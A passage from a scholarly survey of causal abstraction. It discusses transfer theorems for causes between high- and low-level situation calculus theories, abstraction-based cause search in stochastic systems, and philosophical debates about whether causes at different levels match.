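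The high-level theory keeps the actions for driving and updating but replaces removing rubble and evacuating with a single action, "rescue". A refinement mapping assigns a low-level program to each high-level action and a low-level formula to each high-level fluent. A program can run actions in sequence, repeat them or choose freely between them. Here the action "rescue" maps to the program "evacuate or remove rubble", and the fluent "Rob has helped at L1" maps to the formula "Rob has cleared L1 or evacuated it".

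This mapping goes in the opposite direction to the state map τ, which takes low-level states to high-level ones. One high-level action can have many low-level runs, much as one high-level intervention can have many low-level versions.

Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2024), in *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*, set out what it takes for the two theories to fit together. Because a theory may leave some facts open, it can have several models, each of which fills in all the facts. A high-level model and a low-level model match if we can pair their histories, starting with the two initial situations, so that every pair meets these conditions:

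- The two histories agree on every high-level fluent, once we translate it.
- If a high-level action is possible in one history, its program can run to completion in the other, and the resulting histories are also a pair.
- If the program can run to completion, the high-level action is possible, and again the resulting histories are a pair.

Computer scientists call such a pairing a bisimulation. Like a constructive abstraction, it requires two routes to reach the same result, but the routes consist of actions that are possible in the domain. It doesn't require the two levels to agree about what happens when a variable is set to an arbitrary value.

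The high-level theory is a sound abstraction if every low-level model has a matching high-level model. Whatever the high-level theory proves about a sequence of its actions then holds for some run of the corresponding programs. The high-level theory is a complete abstraction if every high-level model has a matching low-level model. It then proves everything the low-level theory proves about high-level actions and fluents.

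A delivery example in *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* shows that an abstraction can be sound without being complete. A shipment has to get from a warehouse to a café, and priority shipments may not take route B. "Priority" translates as "the weather is bad or the shipment is express". The low-level theory includes the fact that this shipment is express, but the high-level theory leaves open whether it has priority. The abstraction is sound because nothing the high-level theory proves is wrong. It is not complete because the high-level theory allows a delivery by route B that the low-level theory rules out. Adding the shipment's priority and a full list of which routes connect which places to the high-level theory makes the abstraction complete.

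### Programs as causes

A program that chooses between actions may achieve an effect on some runs but not others. Banihashemi and colleagues therefore distinguish weak potential causes, which achieve the effect on at least one run, from strong ones, which achieve it on every run. Buying a lottery ticket that wins is a weak cause of winning, because the same program could have produced a losing ticket.

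Their formal definition covers weak causes of an effect that is false before a sequence of programs starts. A program in the sequence is a direct cause if, in some run of the whole sequence, the effect is false just before the program starts, true when it finishes, and true at every later step. This must hold in every model of the theory. An earlier program is an indirect cause if it directly causes a later cause's run to be possible and to have its effect. When every program is a single action, the definition gives the same causes as Batusov and Soutchanski's.

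In the robot example, "evacuate or remove rubble" is a weak cause of some location being clear, since evacuating people would not have cleared it. It is a strong cause of "cleared or evacuated", which, unlike the first effect, is the translation of a high-level fluent. Under a sound abstraction, all runs of a high-level action give each high-level fluent the same value, so causes that carry over from the high-level theory are always strong.

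### Four transfer theorems

Each theorem concerns an effect that is false at the start and true at the end of a sequence of high-level actions. Theorems 15 and 16 go from high-level causes to causes in the low-level programs, and Theorems 18 and 19 go in the other direction.

| Theorem | Direction | Kind of cause | Abstraction | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | High to low | Direct | Sound | Low-level behaviour carries out high-level actions; effects don't lapse midway |
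| 16 | High to low | Indirect | Sound | As for 15, with complete information at the low level |
| 18 | Low to high | Direct | Complete | None stated |
| 19 | Low to high | Indirect | Complete | Complete information at the low level |

The theorems for direct causes also establish that the counterpart is the only direct cause in its sequence. Those for indirect causes assume that some later action is a cause at both levels, and then concern what made that action possible. For this step, the low-level theory must have a single model, because different models could require different conditions.

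In the high-level theory, if Rob updates its software, drives to L1 and performs a rescue, the rescue is the direct cause of Rob having helped, and the drive is an indirect cause. By Theorems 15 and 16, the program "evacuate or remove rubble" is then the direct cause in the low-level theory, and the low-level drive is an indirect cause. Theorems 18 and 19 give the converse, from the low-level theory to the high-level one. Banihashemi and colleagues point out that finding causes in the high-level theory can save effort, since it usually has fewer actions and fluents.

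Theorems 15 and 16 first assume that every sequence of low-level actions the low-level theory allows carries out some sequence of high-level actions, the last of which may be unfinished. The theorems compare only sequences that already have this form, so the argument for Theorem 15 doesn't seem to need the assumption. But anyone who starts from a log of low-level actions needs it, because an action that isn't part of any program has no high-level counterpart that could be identified as a cause.

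Even then, a log may fit more than one high-level description. In an example from *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*, the high-level action A can be carried out by doing C or D, and B by doing D or E. If the log contains only D, and D achieved the effect, we can't say whether A or B was the cause. The paper gives three conditions that together remove this ambiguity. A completed run of one high-level action must not be the beginning of a run of another, must not be extendable into a longer run of the same action, and must contain at least one low-level action.

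### An effect that lapses midway

The second assumption concerns effects that disappear and return while a program runs. Banihashemi and colleagues justify it with an example in which the high-level sequence is α followed by β, and α is the direct cause of a fluent F. In the low-level theory, α is the single action a, and β is b₁ followed by b₂.

| Moment | F in the low-level theory | F in the high-level theory |
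|---|---|---|
| Start | False | False |
| After a (end of α) | True | True |
| After b₁ (midway through β) | False | No such moment |
| After b₂ (end of β) | True | True |

They write that the program for β is the only direct cause in the low-level theory, so the cause changes from α to β between the high-level theory and the low-level one. Their definition doesn't give this result. It requires F to be false just before the causing program starts, but F is true when β's program starts. The program for α doesn't qualify either, because F does not stay true after it. Read literally, the definition gives no direct cause, even though F was false at the start and true at the end.

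The stated result does follow if we look inside the program and apply Batusov and Soutchanski's definition to single actions. F is false before b₂ and true afterwards, so b₂, which belongs to β, is the direct cause. This reading also fits the paper's informal explanation of its definition, in which some action in the program achieves the effect. On both readings α stops being a cause, so some condition against lapses is necessary for Theorem 15.

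But the condition as stated is too weak. It applies to each low-level fluent in a translation separately, requiring any that is true before and after a high-level action to be true throughout. Suppose the high-level fluent "the vase is on a shelf" translates as "the vase is on shelf 1 or shelf 2". A robot unpacks the vase onto shelf 1 and later moves it to shelf 2, which takes two low-level actions, lifting it and setting it down.

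Neither "on shelf 1" nor "on shelf 2" is true both before and after the move, so the condition is met, even though the vase is on no shelf while the robot is holding it. Unpacking the vase is the direct cause of its being on a shelf in the high-level theory, but not in the low-level theory, because there the effect is temporarily false during the move. We can repair Theorem 15 by applying the condition to the whole translated effect, so that if "on shelf 1 or shelf 2" is true before and after a high-level action, it must be true throughout the action.

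With this repair, the proof is short. Suppose a high-level action is the direct cause of an effect. The effect is false just before the action and true at the end of it and of every later action. Matching models agree at these points, so the translated effect has the same values between programs. The repaired condition covers its values within programs, so the action's program meets the definition of a direct cause. No other program does, because the effect is false after every earlier program that might qualify and already true before every later one.

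Theorem 18 goes from low-level causes to high-level ones, and its statement has no condition on lapses. Whether it needs one depends on how the definition is read. Read literally, the definition requires the effect to be true at every low-level step after the causing program finishes. The effect is then true at the end of each later program, and these are the only points the high-level theory represents. The matching high-level action is therefore the direct cause, so the theorem holds without a condition on lapses.

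If we instead take the cause to be the program that contains the decisive action, the paper's example contradicts Theorem 18. The low-level cause is β, because b₂ made F permanently true, but the high-level cause is α. The abstraction can be complete, for instance if each theory has only one model. So on the reading that makes sense of the example, Theorem 18 needs the condition its statement omits.

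### Which way of rescuing became possible

The condition on lapses affects Theorem 19 in the same way, but indirect causes have another problem, which also affects Theorem 16. A variation on the rescue robot example illustrates this problem.

Suppose Rob always carries either a stretcher, which it needs to evacuate people, or a shovel, which it needs to remove rubble. Rob drives to L1 with the stretcher, swaps it for the shovel, and then performs a rescue. Since Rob now has the shovel, the rescue must consist of removing rubble. The high-level theory has the actions "drive", "swap" and "rescue", but no fluent for which tool Rob is carrying.

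| Action Rob has just performed | Is a rescue possible? | Is removing rubble possible? |
|---|---|---|
| None (still at the station) | No | No |
| Drive to L1 | Yes | No |
| Swap the stretcher for the shovel | Yes | Yes |

In the high-level theory, the drive made the rescue possible, and the swap is not a cause of Rob having helped. In the low-level theory, the swap is an indirect cause because it made the actual run of the rescue program possible. The drive is still an indirect cause, since Rob could not have removed rubble at L1 while at the station, whatever it was carrying.

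The example meets all the stated conditions. Rob always has one of the two tools, so a rescue is possible exactly when Rob is at L1, and each run of the rescue program has the same high-level effect. We can specify both theories completely, which makes the abstraction sound and complete. Every program takes one step, so nothing can stop holding partway through one. Yet Theorem 16 implies that the drive directly enabled the removal of rubble, but in fact the swap did. Theorem 19 implies that the swap is a cause in the high-level theory, but it isn't.

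The mismatch arises because the rescue is possible in the high-level theory if there is some possible way to perform it, while the low-level definition depends on the particular way Rob used. It disappears if all the runs of a high-level action become possible together, as they do in the original example, where both kinds of rescue require only that Rob be at L1. A high-level theory that mentions the tool could also make "evacuate" and "remove rubble" separate actions, but it would then have no general concept of a rescue.

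### Searching an abstract model of a stochastic system

*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour, 2025) uses a coarse model to find causes in a detailed one more quickly. The low-level model is a Markov chain, which consists of states and the probabilities of moving from each state to the next. The paper adopts the philosopher Luke Fenton-Glynn's probabilistic extension of the Halpern–Pearl definition. Roughly, a cause must make the effect more probable than it is in counterfactual runs without the cause. The actual and counterfactual runs must also agree on a chosen set of propositions, W, which serves as the witness.

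In their small example, a car has to climb out of a valley and fails if it stops before a flag. After one step, noise has put it in one of two states, each with probability 0.5. In one, the car is at position 0.3, moving at 0.01 and accelerating forwards. The probability of failing by way of this state is 0.345, and the probability of failing without passing through it is 0.15, so the state is a cause of the failure. W is empty here.

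The search starts by merging states that satisfy the same predicates, such as "the position is at least 0.4". Merged states may have different chances of failure, so the abstract model gives a range instead of a single probability. A set of abstract states counts as a cause only if the lowest probability of the effect with the cause exceeds the highest probability without it. This is like the stricter rule for total cholesterol, which requires every low-level version of a change to remove the effect.

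An SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying logical and arithmetic constraints, searches for a suitable set of states. If the solver finds none, the algorithm splits one abstract state into finer ones and tries again. It splits either the state that merges the most different behaviours or the one with the widest range of probabilities of reaching the effect.

In the car example, the first abstraction merges the causing state with two others. The lowest probability of failing through the merged state is 0.1, which does not exceed 0.15, so the test fails. After the algorithm splits the merged state into three, the test again compares 0.345 with 0.15, and the solver finds the cause.

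These figures don't quite match the paper's solver constraints, which count the whole probability of reaching a candidate cause as long as any chance of the effect remains. By that measure, the figure for the causing state would be 0.5 instead of 0.345. The state still passes, but a state that is likely to be reached and seldom leads to failure could pass too.

Rafieioskouei and colleagues prove that any cause found in the abstract model is also a cause in the original one, provided the abstraction does not hide differences in the propositions in W. One way to meet this condition is to merge states only when doing so preserves those differences. The other is to divide the original model into parts in which all runs already agree on W, ignoring how long each value lasts. The number of runs to compare can grow exponentially if paths often separate and rejoin.

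The guarantee holds only from the abstract model to the original. A low-level cause may not appear in the abstract model, as in the first attempt with the car, so the algorithm adds detail until a cause appears.

The case studies are a larger version of the car problem, a simulated lunar lander, and an F-16 autopilot simulator whose two tasks are to reach a target speed and to reach a target altitude. Since the simulators were deterministic, the researchers added noise and generated the transition probabilities at random. The times below are averages over ten runs, in seconds. "Most behaviours" and "widest range" are the two rules for choosing which state to split.

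| System | States | Original model | Abstract, most behaviours | Abstract, widest range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 27,547 | 18.37 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Lunar lander | 192 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Lunar lander | 5,670 | 6.63 | 18.63 | 4.01 |
| Lunar lander | 47,915 | 39.15 | 11.09 | 9.92 |
| F-16, speed | 13,842 | 9,582.02 | 634.01 | 396.12 |
| F-16, altitude | 403 | 13.19 | 39.63 | 6.15 |
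| F-16, altitude | 6,535 | 7,463.79 | 490.26 | 319.52 |

For the largest F-16 model, abstraction cut the search from more than two and a half hours to under seven minutes. On some smaller models, using abstraction took longer than searching the original model, because building and refining the abstract model took more time than it saved. If the initial predicates merge states where the effect holds with states where it doesn't, the probability of reaching the effect becomes unclear.

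In one altitude run, the aircraft had to climb from 1,000 to about 1,400 feet. The algorithm identified the cause of failure as a single state, with exact values for altitude, speed, angle of attack, pitch and G-force, from which failure was certain. In the researchers' explanation, turbulence made the aircraft climb too fast, and the autopilot's abrupt correction then exceeded the G-force limit. The algorithm's answer contains neither "turbulence" nor "correction". The algorithm's predicates divide up the simulator's variables to make the search faster, and someone still has to translate the result into concepts a pilot would use.

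## Whether causes at different levels should match

Philosophers have long argued about whether causes at different levels match, mostly without using maps between models. Gallow, in *The Emergence of Causation*, begins with Zimbabwe, whose monetary policy caused hyperinflation. At the finest level, the policy and the hyperinflation both consisted of particles moving in particular ways. The disputed principle is that the policy caused the hyperinflation exactly when the particle events behind the one caused the particle events behind the other. In general,

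C caused E if and only if c caused e

where C and E are high-level events, and c and e are their low-level realisers, meaning the complete physical events that C and E consisted of on that occasion. If the principle is true, causal verdicts carry over in both directions.

### Kim's reduction and the exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim treated the principle as a method for reducing large-scale causation to small-scale causation. To explain how one property causes another, we find the microscopic property each depends on and show that these two are causally connected. Huw Price preferred to think of a single large causal relation as many tiny ones. Gallow replies that the two views are equivalent if we combine all the tiny causes into one low-level event and all the tiny effects into another.

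Kim is also known for the exclusion argument, which threatens any high-level cause that doesn't reduce to a low-level one. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, sketch it for mental causes. With an intention to point as the example, the steps are:

1. Suppose that the intention causes a finger to move.
2. The physical world is causally closed, so some physical property is sufficient for the movement.
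3. This property is presumably the brain state on which the intention supervenes, which means that the intention could not have been different without some physical difference.
4. By the exclusion principle, if a property is causally sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it causes that effect.

So the intention doesn't cause the movement, which contradicts the first step.

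Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* uses a scene from Ray Bradbury's *Dandelion Wine* to show why exclusion is tempting. A boy named Douglas gives orders to his town, and soon the courthouse clock booms. The clock's machinery guaranteed the boom, so Douglas's orders were irrelevant to it. But physical events also guaranteed that Douglas's finger would point east, so by the same reasoning his decision to point was irrelevant too.

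*Determinables, Determinates, and Causal Relevance* (2020) summarises Kim as arguing that physical events pre-empt mental ones unless the effect is overdetermined (has two sufficient causes at once) or mental properties reduce to physical ones. Kim's recipe is a way to carry out this reduction.

### Three positions and Lewis's two theories

Gallow sorts theories of causation into three groups. Causal reductionists accept both high-level causes and the principle. Causal eliminativists think that causal relations hold only between low-level events. Causal emergentists accept high-level causes but reject the principle.

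Strong eliminativists think that phrases such as "the Weimar Republic's monetary policy" name low-level events, so there are no separate high-level events. Weak eliminativists accept high-level events but deny that they cause anything.

Emergentism, as Gallow defines it, is only the view that the facts about which low-level events caused which aren't enough to settle all the facts about high-level causes. It doesn't require new forces or laws, and it allows that the physical facts as a whole may settle them.

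David Lewis proposed two theories of causation that fall on opposite sides of this divide. In the 1973 theory, one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second, and a chain of such dependence links a cause to its effect. Suppose John is a bit drunk and says hello loudly. If he had been sober, he would still have said hello, but quietly. Under this theory, the drink caused the loud hello but not the hello, even though the loud hello is just a more specific version of the hello.

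The same thing happens with realisers. The moon wanes and a window shatters somewhere. If any particle in the moon had moved slightly differently, its gravitational pull on the window would have changed slightly, and the glass would not have shattered in precisely the way it did. The 1973 theory therefore implies that the low-level realiser of the waning caused the low-level realiser of the shattering. But the window would have shattered without the waning, so the theory also implies that the waning did not cause the shattering, and this mismatch between levels makes the theory emergentist.

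Lewis's 2000 theory replaces dependence with influence. One event influences another if altering when or how the first happens would alter when, how or whether the second happens. It no longer matters whether an altered hello is still the same hello. Any alteration of a realiser is also an alteration of the high-level event it realises. So if c influences e, and they realise C and E, then C influences E, which is one direction of the reductionist principle. Gallow argues that the other direction holds in worlds with laws like ours, where if a large change to a cause would affect something, a small change would too.

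### A distant planet and stagflation

Gallow's argument against reductionism is that low-level causes are abundant while high-level causes are scarce. It concerns Gliese 163c, a planet about 49 light years away, and the stagflation of the 1970s. These three claims cannot all be true:

1. If the low-level realiser of C caused the low-level realiser of E, then C caused E.
2. One trip of Gliese 163c around its star, starting in 1900, did not cause stagflation.
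3. The low-level realiser of that trip caused the low-level realiser of stagflation.

Reductionists have to accept claim 1 because it is half of their principle, and strong eliminativists have to accept it because they think C and c are the same event. Claim 2 seems obvious. Gallow derives claim 3 from each of the leading theories of causation, although it sounds absurd.

| Theory | How the planet's particles affect the economy's particles |
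|---|---|
| Counterfactual | A slight change to the planet would change its pull on every particle on Earth |
| Regularity | The planet's exact state is a needed part of a condition that guarantees the economy's exact state |
| Probabilistic | Given the state of the rest of the universe, the planet's exact state raises the probability of the economy's exact state to 1 |
| Physical process | Light that struck the planet later strikes particles on Earth |
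| Interventionist | An intervention on the planet's particles would change the economy's particles |

Gallow concludes that claim 1 is false, and with it reductionism and strong eliminativism.

The abundance of causes depends on how finely we describe the effect. A slight change to the planet would alter the paths of particles on Earth, but it would not change prices. So small changes to the planet make no difference when the effect in question is stagflation rather than the exact particle motions that realised it. Causal abstraction usually describes effects coarsely too. Many of Gallow's abundant causes produce effects that a high-level model cannot express, such as the speed of relief in the aspirin example.

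### Replies from reductionists and eliminativists

Some reductionists reject claim 2 and try to explain why it seems true. Lewis accepted that almost everything before an event is among its causes, but argued that we are entitled to ignore negligible influences, just as we say there is nothing in the fridge even though it contains air. The philosopher Alyssa Ney similarly suggests that when we talk, we single out only a few of an event's many causes.

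Gallow objects that the size of an influence doesn't match what people call a cause. In one example, Sabeen puts a deadly poison in Stephanie's drink. You can't stop this, so you add a powerful anaesthetic, and Stephanie dies quickly and without pain. The anaesthetic changed the death a great deal, and more than the poison did, especially if the anaesthetic alone would have killed Stephanie slightly later. Yet we say that the poison, not the anaesthetic, caused her death.

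A reductionist might answer that the poison affected whether there was a death, and that this kind of influence matters more. Gallow replies that this answer would exclude both Suzy's throw and Billy's, since neither affects whether the window shatters. But this is true only if we may not hold anything fixed. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit, as the modified Halpern–Pearl definition allows, whether the window shatters depends on Suzy's throw.

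Michael Strevens, who calls irreducible high-level causal relations extravagant, has a different reply. On Strevens's view, "carbon emissions caused climate change" means that the emissions are part of the causal explanation of climate change, not that a basic causal relation holds between two high-level events. A weak eliminativist can therefore accept the sentence without accepting high-level causation. As *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* describes Strevens's approach, the best cause to cite is the most general condition that is still sufficient for the effect. An explanation of stagflation leaves out the planet's exact motion because the other conditions are sufficient for stagflation.

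Gallow responds with the example of a herb that makes you sleepy. If we both already know that the herb made you sleepy, adding "because it has a dormitive virtue" explains nothing, since a dormitive virtue is just a power to cause sleep. But "the herb's dormitive virtue caused your sleepiness" still seems true, so a causal claim can be true without being a good explanation. This is a weak reason to reject the whole approach, since someone could find the causal claim as odd as the explanation. Gallow also grants that opponents can always add another account of how people talk, and ultimately relies on the argument that emergentism is simpler.

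### A pigeon that pecks at anything red

The exclusion argument supports the more detailed cause. Yablo argued in 1992 that detail can count against a cause. His example is Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red targets and nothing else, who pecks at a scarlet target. According to The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), Yablo thinks it is better to say that the red colour caused the peck than that the scarlet colour did, and he also makes the stronger claim that only the first statement is true.

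The general idea is that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with just enough detail to bring the effect about. Yablo defines this using screening off. One candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. Red screens off scarlet because Sophie would have pecked at a red target of another shade. But scarlet doesn't screen off red, since nothing can be scarlet without being red.

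Yablo treats the less specific state as part of the more specific one, much as being red is part of being scarlet. A cause must then screen off anything it is part of, and none of its own parts may screen it off. Red screens off scarlet, so scarlet is ruled out. Being coloured does not screen off red, because Sophie would not have pecked at a coloured target that wasn't red, so red meets both conditions when compared with these alternatives. If mental states are similarly part of the brain states that realise them, a pain can be a better candidate than its brain state for the cause of a wince, provided the same pain in a different brain state would also have led to the wince.

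A property and its realiser can therefore never both be proportional causes of the same effect. Red, for example, is a proportional cause only if it screens off scarlet, and if it does, scarlet is not a proportional cause.

Yablo compares only candidate causes related as part and whole. If a candidate had to screen off every other candidate without being screened off itself, often none would qualify as the cause. Treating each comparison as a coin toss, Yablo calculates that neither of two candidates would qualify 56 percent of the time, and that none of five would qualify 98 percent of the time.

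### When a high-level cause excludes its realiser

List and Menzies reach the same verdict on the pigeon by defining a cause as something that makes a difference. Property F makes a difference to G if G is present in all the nearest possible situations with F and absent from all the nearest ones without F. The first condition can fail even when F and G both happened, because the nearest situations with F can include others besides the actual one, and G may be absent from some of them.

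In one example, a drug comes in doses of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 milligrams, and any dose of at least 150 cures the illness. A patient takes 150 and recovers. Taking at least 150 milligrams made the difference. Taking exactly 150 did not, because 200 would also have worked, and neither did taking more than 50, because 100 would have failed.

List and Menzies also discuss an experiment at Caltech, where Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5 percent accuracy. Many patterns of firing give the same average, so many patterns can realise the same intention. List and Menzies conclude that the intention made the difference to the reach and that the particular pattern of firing did not.

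Their main result covers any high-level property M, its actual realiser N and an effect B. Both M and N make a difference to B exactly when three conditions hold:

- B happens in all the nearest situations with M.
- B doesn't happen in any of the nearest situations without M.
- B doesn't happen in any of the nearest situations without N that still have M.

The first two conditions state that M makes a difference to B. They also guarantee that B happens in the nearest situations with N, because those situations have M. For N to make a difference to B, B must not happen in any of the nearest situations without N. The second condition covers those that also lack M, and the third covers those that have M.

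A high-level cause excludes its realiser as a cause when the effect would still have happened in some nearest situation where the high-level cause had a different realiser. List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion, and call such a causal relation realisation-insensitive. Exclusion can also go upwards, with the realiser excluding the high-level property. For example, if a pigeon pecks only at scarlet targets, it pecks because the target is scarlet, not because it is red. Unlike Yablo's conditions, List and Menzies's also allow both a high-level property M and its realiser N to be causes, if a small change to how M is realised would have prevented the effect. The exclusion principle is therefore true of some systems and false of others.

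Kim would not accept this as a refutation, because his principle concerns causation as production, not as difference-making. List and Menzies reply that nobody has made the idea of production clear enough. If production means only that the cause guarantees the effect, then a man's taking a contraceptive pill produces his not becoming pregnant, even though he would not have become pregnant without it.

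### Choosing the alternative to scarlet

Both sides agree about how Sophie behaves. Whether scarlet is a cause of her pecking depends on which alternatives to scarlet we consider. In a small model of the case, let K be the colour of the target (scarlet, crimson or green), and let P be 1 if Sophie pecks and 0 if she doesn't. P is 1 if K is scarlet or crimson, and 0 if K is green. The target is actually scarlet.

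| Test | What Sophie does | Is scarlet a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Try the nearest alternative, which is crimson | Pecks | No |
| Try the nearest alternative, which is green | Doesn't peck | Yes |
| Find any alternative that stops the peck | Doesn't peck at green | Yes |
| Require every alternative to stop the peck | Pecks at crimson | No |

List and Menzies's test compares scarlet with its nearest alternatives, and they assume that some of these are other reds. If the experimenter had only scarlet and green cards, scarlet would make a difference by their test too. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition requires only one alternative that changes the outcome, so setting K to green is enough for scarlet to count as a cause.

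Merging scarlet and crimson into "red" gives a constructive abstraction in which Sophie pecks exactly when the target is red. Red is a cause in the high-level model and scarlet is a cause in the low-level one, so under the Halpern–Pearl definition neither excludes the other.

Replacing K with a variable for whether the target is scarlet does not avoid the choice. "Not scarlet" covers both crimson and green, so setting the variable to "not scarlet" is ambiguous in the same way as setting total cholesterol to medium. McDonnell (2016), in *Causal exclusion and the limits of proportionality*, reports that the philosopher James Woodward saw no reason to assume that another realiser would take over unless some backup mechanism guaranteed it. So Woodward disagrees with List and Menzies partly about what would have happened instead, not only about what causation is.

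The same choice affects whether the distant planet's state counts as a cause of stagflation. The any-alternative test could include a state in which the planet's particles are heading for Earth at nearly the speed of light and would destroy the economy before the 1970s. If the model allows that state, the planet's actual state was a but-for cause of stagflation even when we describe the effect coarsely. It was not a but-for cause if the model allows only small changes to the planet's state.

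The definitions also differ in whether they check other ways of realising the same cause. If a pigeon pecks only at scarlet, removing red still prevents the peck, which is all AC2 requires. List and Menzies also require that the pigeon would peck at other reds, and this one would not. With causal models, this check has to come from the abstraction. "The pigeon pecks exactly when the target is red" is not a constructive abstraction for this pigeon, because scarlet and crimson are both red but only scarlet makes it peck.

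### Objections to proportionality

McDonnell argues that if causes must be proportional, many ordinary causal claims are false. On that requirement, Socrates' drinking hemlock did not cause his death, because another poison would also have killed him, and a dog's bark did not wake the baby, because any loud noise would have. One could reply that the nearest alternative to hemlock was no poison at all, but the pigeon example doesn't specify the nearest alternative to scarlet either.

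Cases of pre-emption are harder. Suppose Suzy throws the only rock and breaks a window, but Billy would have thrown it if she had not. Philosophers agree that Suzy's throw was a cause, and we get that result by holding fixed that Billy did not throw. But Suzy's throw doesn't make a difference in List and Menzies's sense, whereas "a child threw the rock" arguably does. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* notes a related worry, which it credits to Carolina Sartorio, that if proportionality removes particular people from causes, it separates causation from moral responsibility.

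Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that proportionality doesn't favour the high-level cause. Woodward's version requires different values of the cause to go with different values of the effect. A variable with only the values "scarlet" and "cyan" meets this requirement, since Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" also meets it, so the requirement gives no reason to prefer the high-level variable.

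Adding a requirement that the cause variable cover every way of getting a peck would go too far. Sophie might also peck if someone offered her food, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum, so the best cause would be "a red target, or food, or tickling, or electrical stimulation". Woodward answers that scientists would use separate variables for these because they work through separate pathways. Strevens instead requires the processes that lead to the effect to be sufficiently alike. Both answers add a rule for choosing variables that proportionality doesn't supply.

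McDonnell would keep proportionality as a guide to good explanations, but not as a condition on causes. Others have tried to repair the stronger view. For example, *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* (Jäger, 2021) replaces List and Menzies's account with one closer to Yablo's that still allows high-level causes.

### Low-level causes that rest on high-level ones

If both levels can contain causes, it may be a mistake to treat causes at one level as competing with causes at the other. Tiehen (2011) argues in *Disproportional mental causation* that any account on which mental states compete with their realisers faces counterexamples, and that accounts without competition avoid them.

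Lee (2021), in *Building low level causation out of high level causation*, accepts causes at both levels and argues that low-level causation sometimes holds because of high-level causation. Suppose someone feels thirsty and drinks. Both the thirst and the neural event that realised it caused the drinking. On Lee's view, the neural event caused the drinking because it was a way of being thirsty, and being thirsty caused the drinking.

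The argument starts from ordinary causal chains. The jury's verdict caused Socrates' death because it caused him to drink hemlock, which caused his death. Lee extends this reasoning to chains where one link is not causal. Martha Stewart's sale of certain stocks caused her to go to jail because, in making the sale, she broke the law, and breaking the law caused her to go to jail. The law-breaking consisted of the sale and was not caused by it. The neural event is related to the thirst in the same way.

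An obvious objection is that the neural event has its effect through other physical events, independently of the thirst. Lee replies with an example of two machines that flash coloured lights. The second flashes green whenever the first flashes red, but no particular shade of red leads to any particular shade of green. A scarlet flash from the first machine causes a green flash from the second because flashing scarlet is a way of flashing red. The example shows that a low-level cause need not act through a separate low-level route. Neurons may not be like this, since they presumably do have such a route.

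Lee's principle applies only when both causal relations already hold, so it cannot establish whether a high-level cause has a low-level counterpart. But it counts against assuming that the low-level model's verdict is always better.

### The right level for the effect

Philosophers have mostly asked how detailed a cause should be for a given effect. Eberhardt, Fang and Zhang (2024), in *Proportionality and the Effect-of-Cause Question*, ask how detailed the effect should be for a given cause. These questions have different answers when Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red, pecks at a scarlet target. Scarlet is not proportional to pecking, since she would have pecked at another shade of red, nor is it proportional to any more specific kind of pecking. If we allowed only proportional pairs, scarlet might have no effect at all. They find it more reasonable to count the peck as an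 effect of scarlet.

They propose choosing the most specific effect on which the cause has a definite influence, meaning that every way of bringing about the cause gives the same probabilities for the effect. The cause should be described as generally as this test allows. If a scarlet target makes Sophie peck, it also makes her touch the target, but "pecking" is the better description of the effect because it is more specific.

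This helps explain why mental causes usually go with mental or behavioural effects. An intention to reach for an apple has a fairly definite influence on whether the hand reaches it, but not on the exact path of each muscle fibre, because that path depends on how the brain realised the intention.

However, there may be no single best effect. In an example from Eberhardt and colleagues, a cause has two versions and the effect has four possible values. One version gives the values probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other gives 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. If we merge the first value with the second and the third with the fourth, both versions give each pair a probability of 0.5. The same is true if we merge the first with the third and the second with the fourth. Neither merged effect is more specific than the other.

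### What each position implies for transfer

For models whose maps match high-level events with their realisers, the positions make different predictions.

| Position | If the high-level event is a cause, is its realiser? | If the realiser is a cause, is the high-level event? |
|---|---|---|
| Reductionism | Always | Always |
| Strong eliminativism | Always, since they are the same event | Always, since they are the same event |
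| Weak eliminativism | There are no high-level causes | Never |
| Gallow's emergentism | Yes, with laws like ours | Often not |
| Yablo's proportionality | Never, for the same effect | Never, for the same effect |
| List and Menzies | Only if the effect is sensitive to the realiser | Only if the high-level event also makes a difference |
| Lee | Not settled by the principle | Not settled by the principle |

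Gallow's claim that causal verdicts carry over from higher to lower levels is not very informative, because it follows from the view that, with laws like ours, any low-level event is a cause of any later one.

The results for constructive abstraction under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition come closest to emergentism. Every high-level cause has a corresponding low-level cause, but many low-level causes have no high-level counterpart. However, the low-level cause may be only part of what realises the high-level cause. For example, when a motion passes with three yes votes, two of them are enough to explain why it passed.

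The high-level cause in the pixel example depended on an impossible pair of counts. The example is therefore better evidence of a bad test than of a cause that exists only at the high level, and it supports emergentism less than it might seem to.

Glynn (2013), in *Is There High-Level Causation?*, suggests that many laws in sciences such as biology and economics may hold only when the microscopic details are right. If so, a few unusual realisers of a high-level cause would not produce its usual effect, and no exact constructive abstraction would be possible. Glynn thinks it is best to treat such laws as probabilistic.

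None of these positions resolves the parcel example, where the choice of route caused the delivery in the low-level model but not in the high-level one. The verdicts differ because the models represent what happened between the choice and the delivery differently. The choice and the delivery are the same events in both models, so the difference cannot come from comparing an event with its realiser. Reductionists and emergentists must both either reject one of the models or use a definition that gives the same verdict in each. Gallow later set out to provide such a definition.

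## Definitions of actual cause meant to agree across models

When two good models of the same events give different verdicts about causes, the problem may be the definition of cause. This is easiest to test with the simplest kind of map, which keeps some low-level variables unchanged and drops the rest. Both models then contain the same candidate causes and effects, so nobody has to decide which events correspond.

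### Conservative extensions

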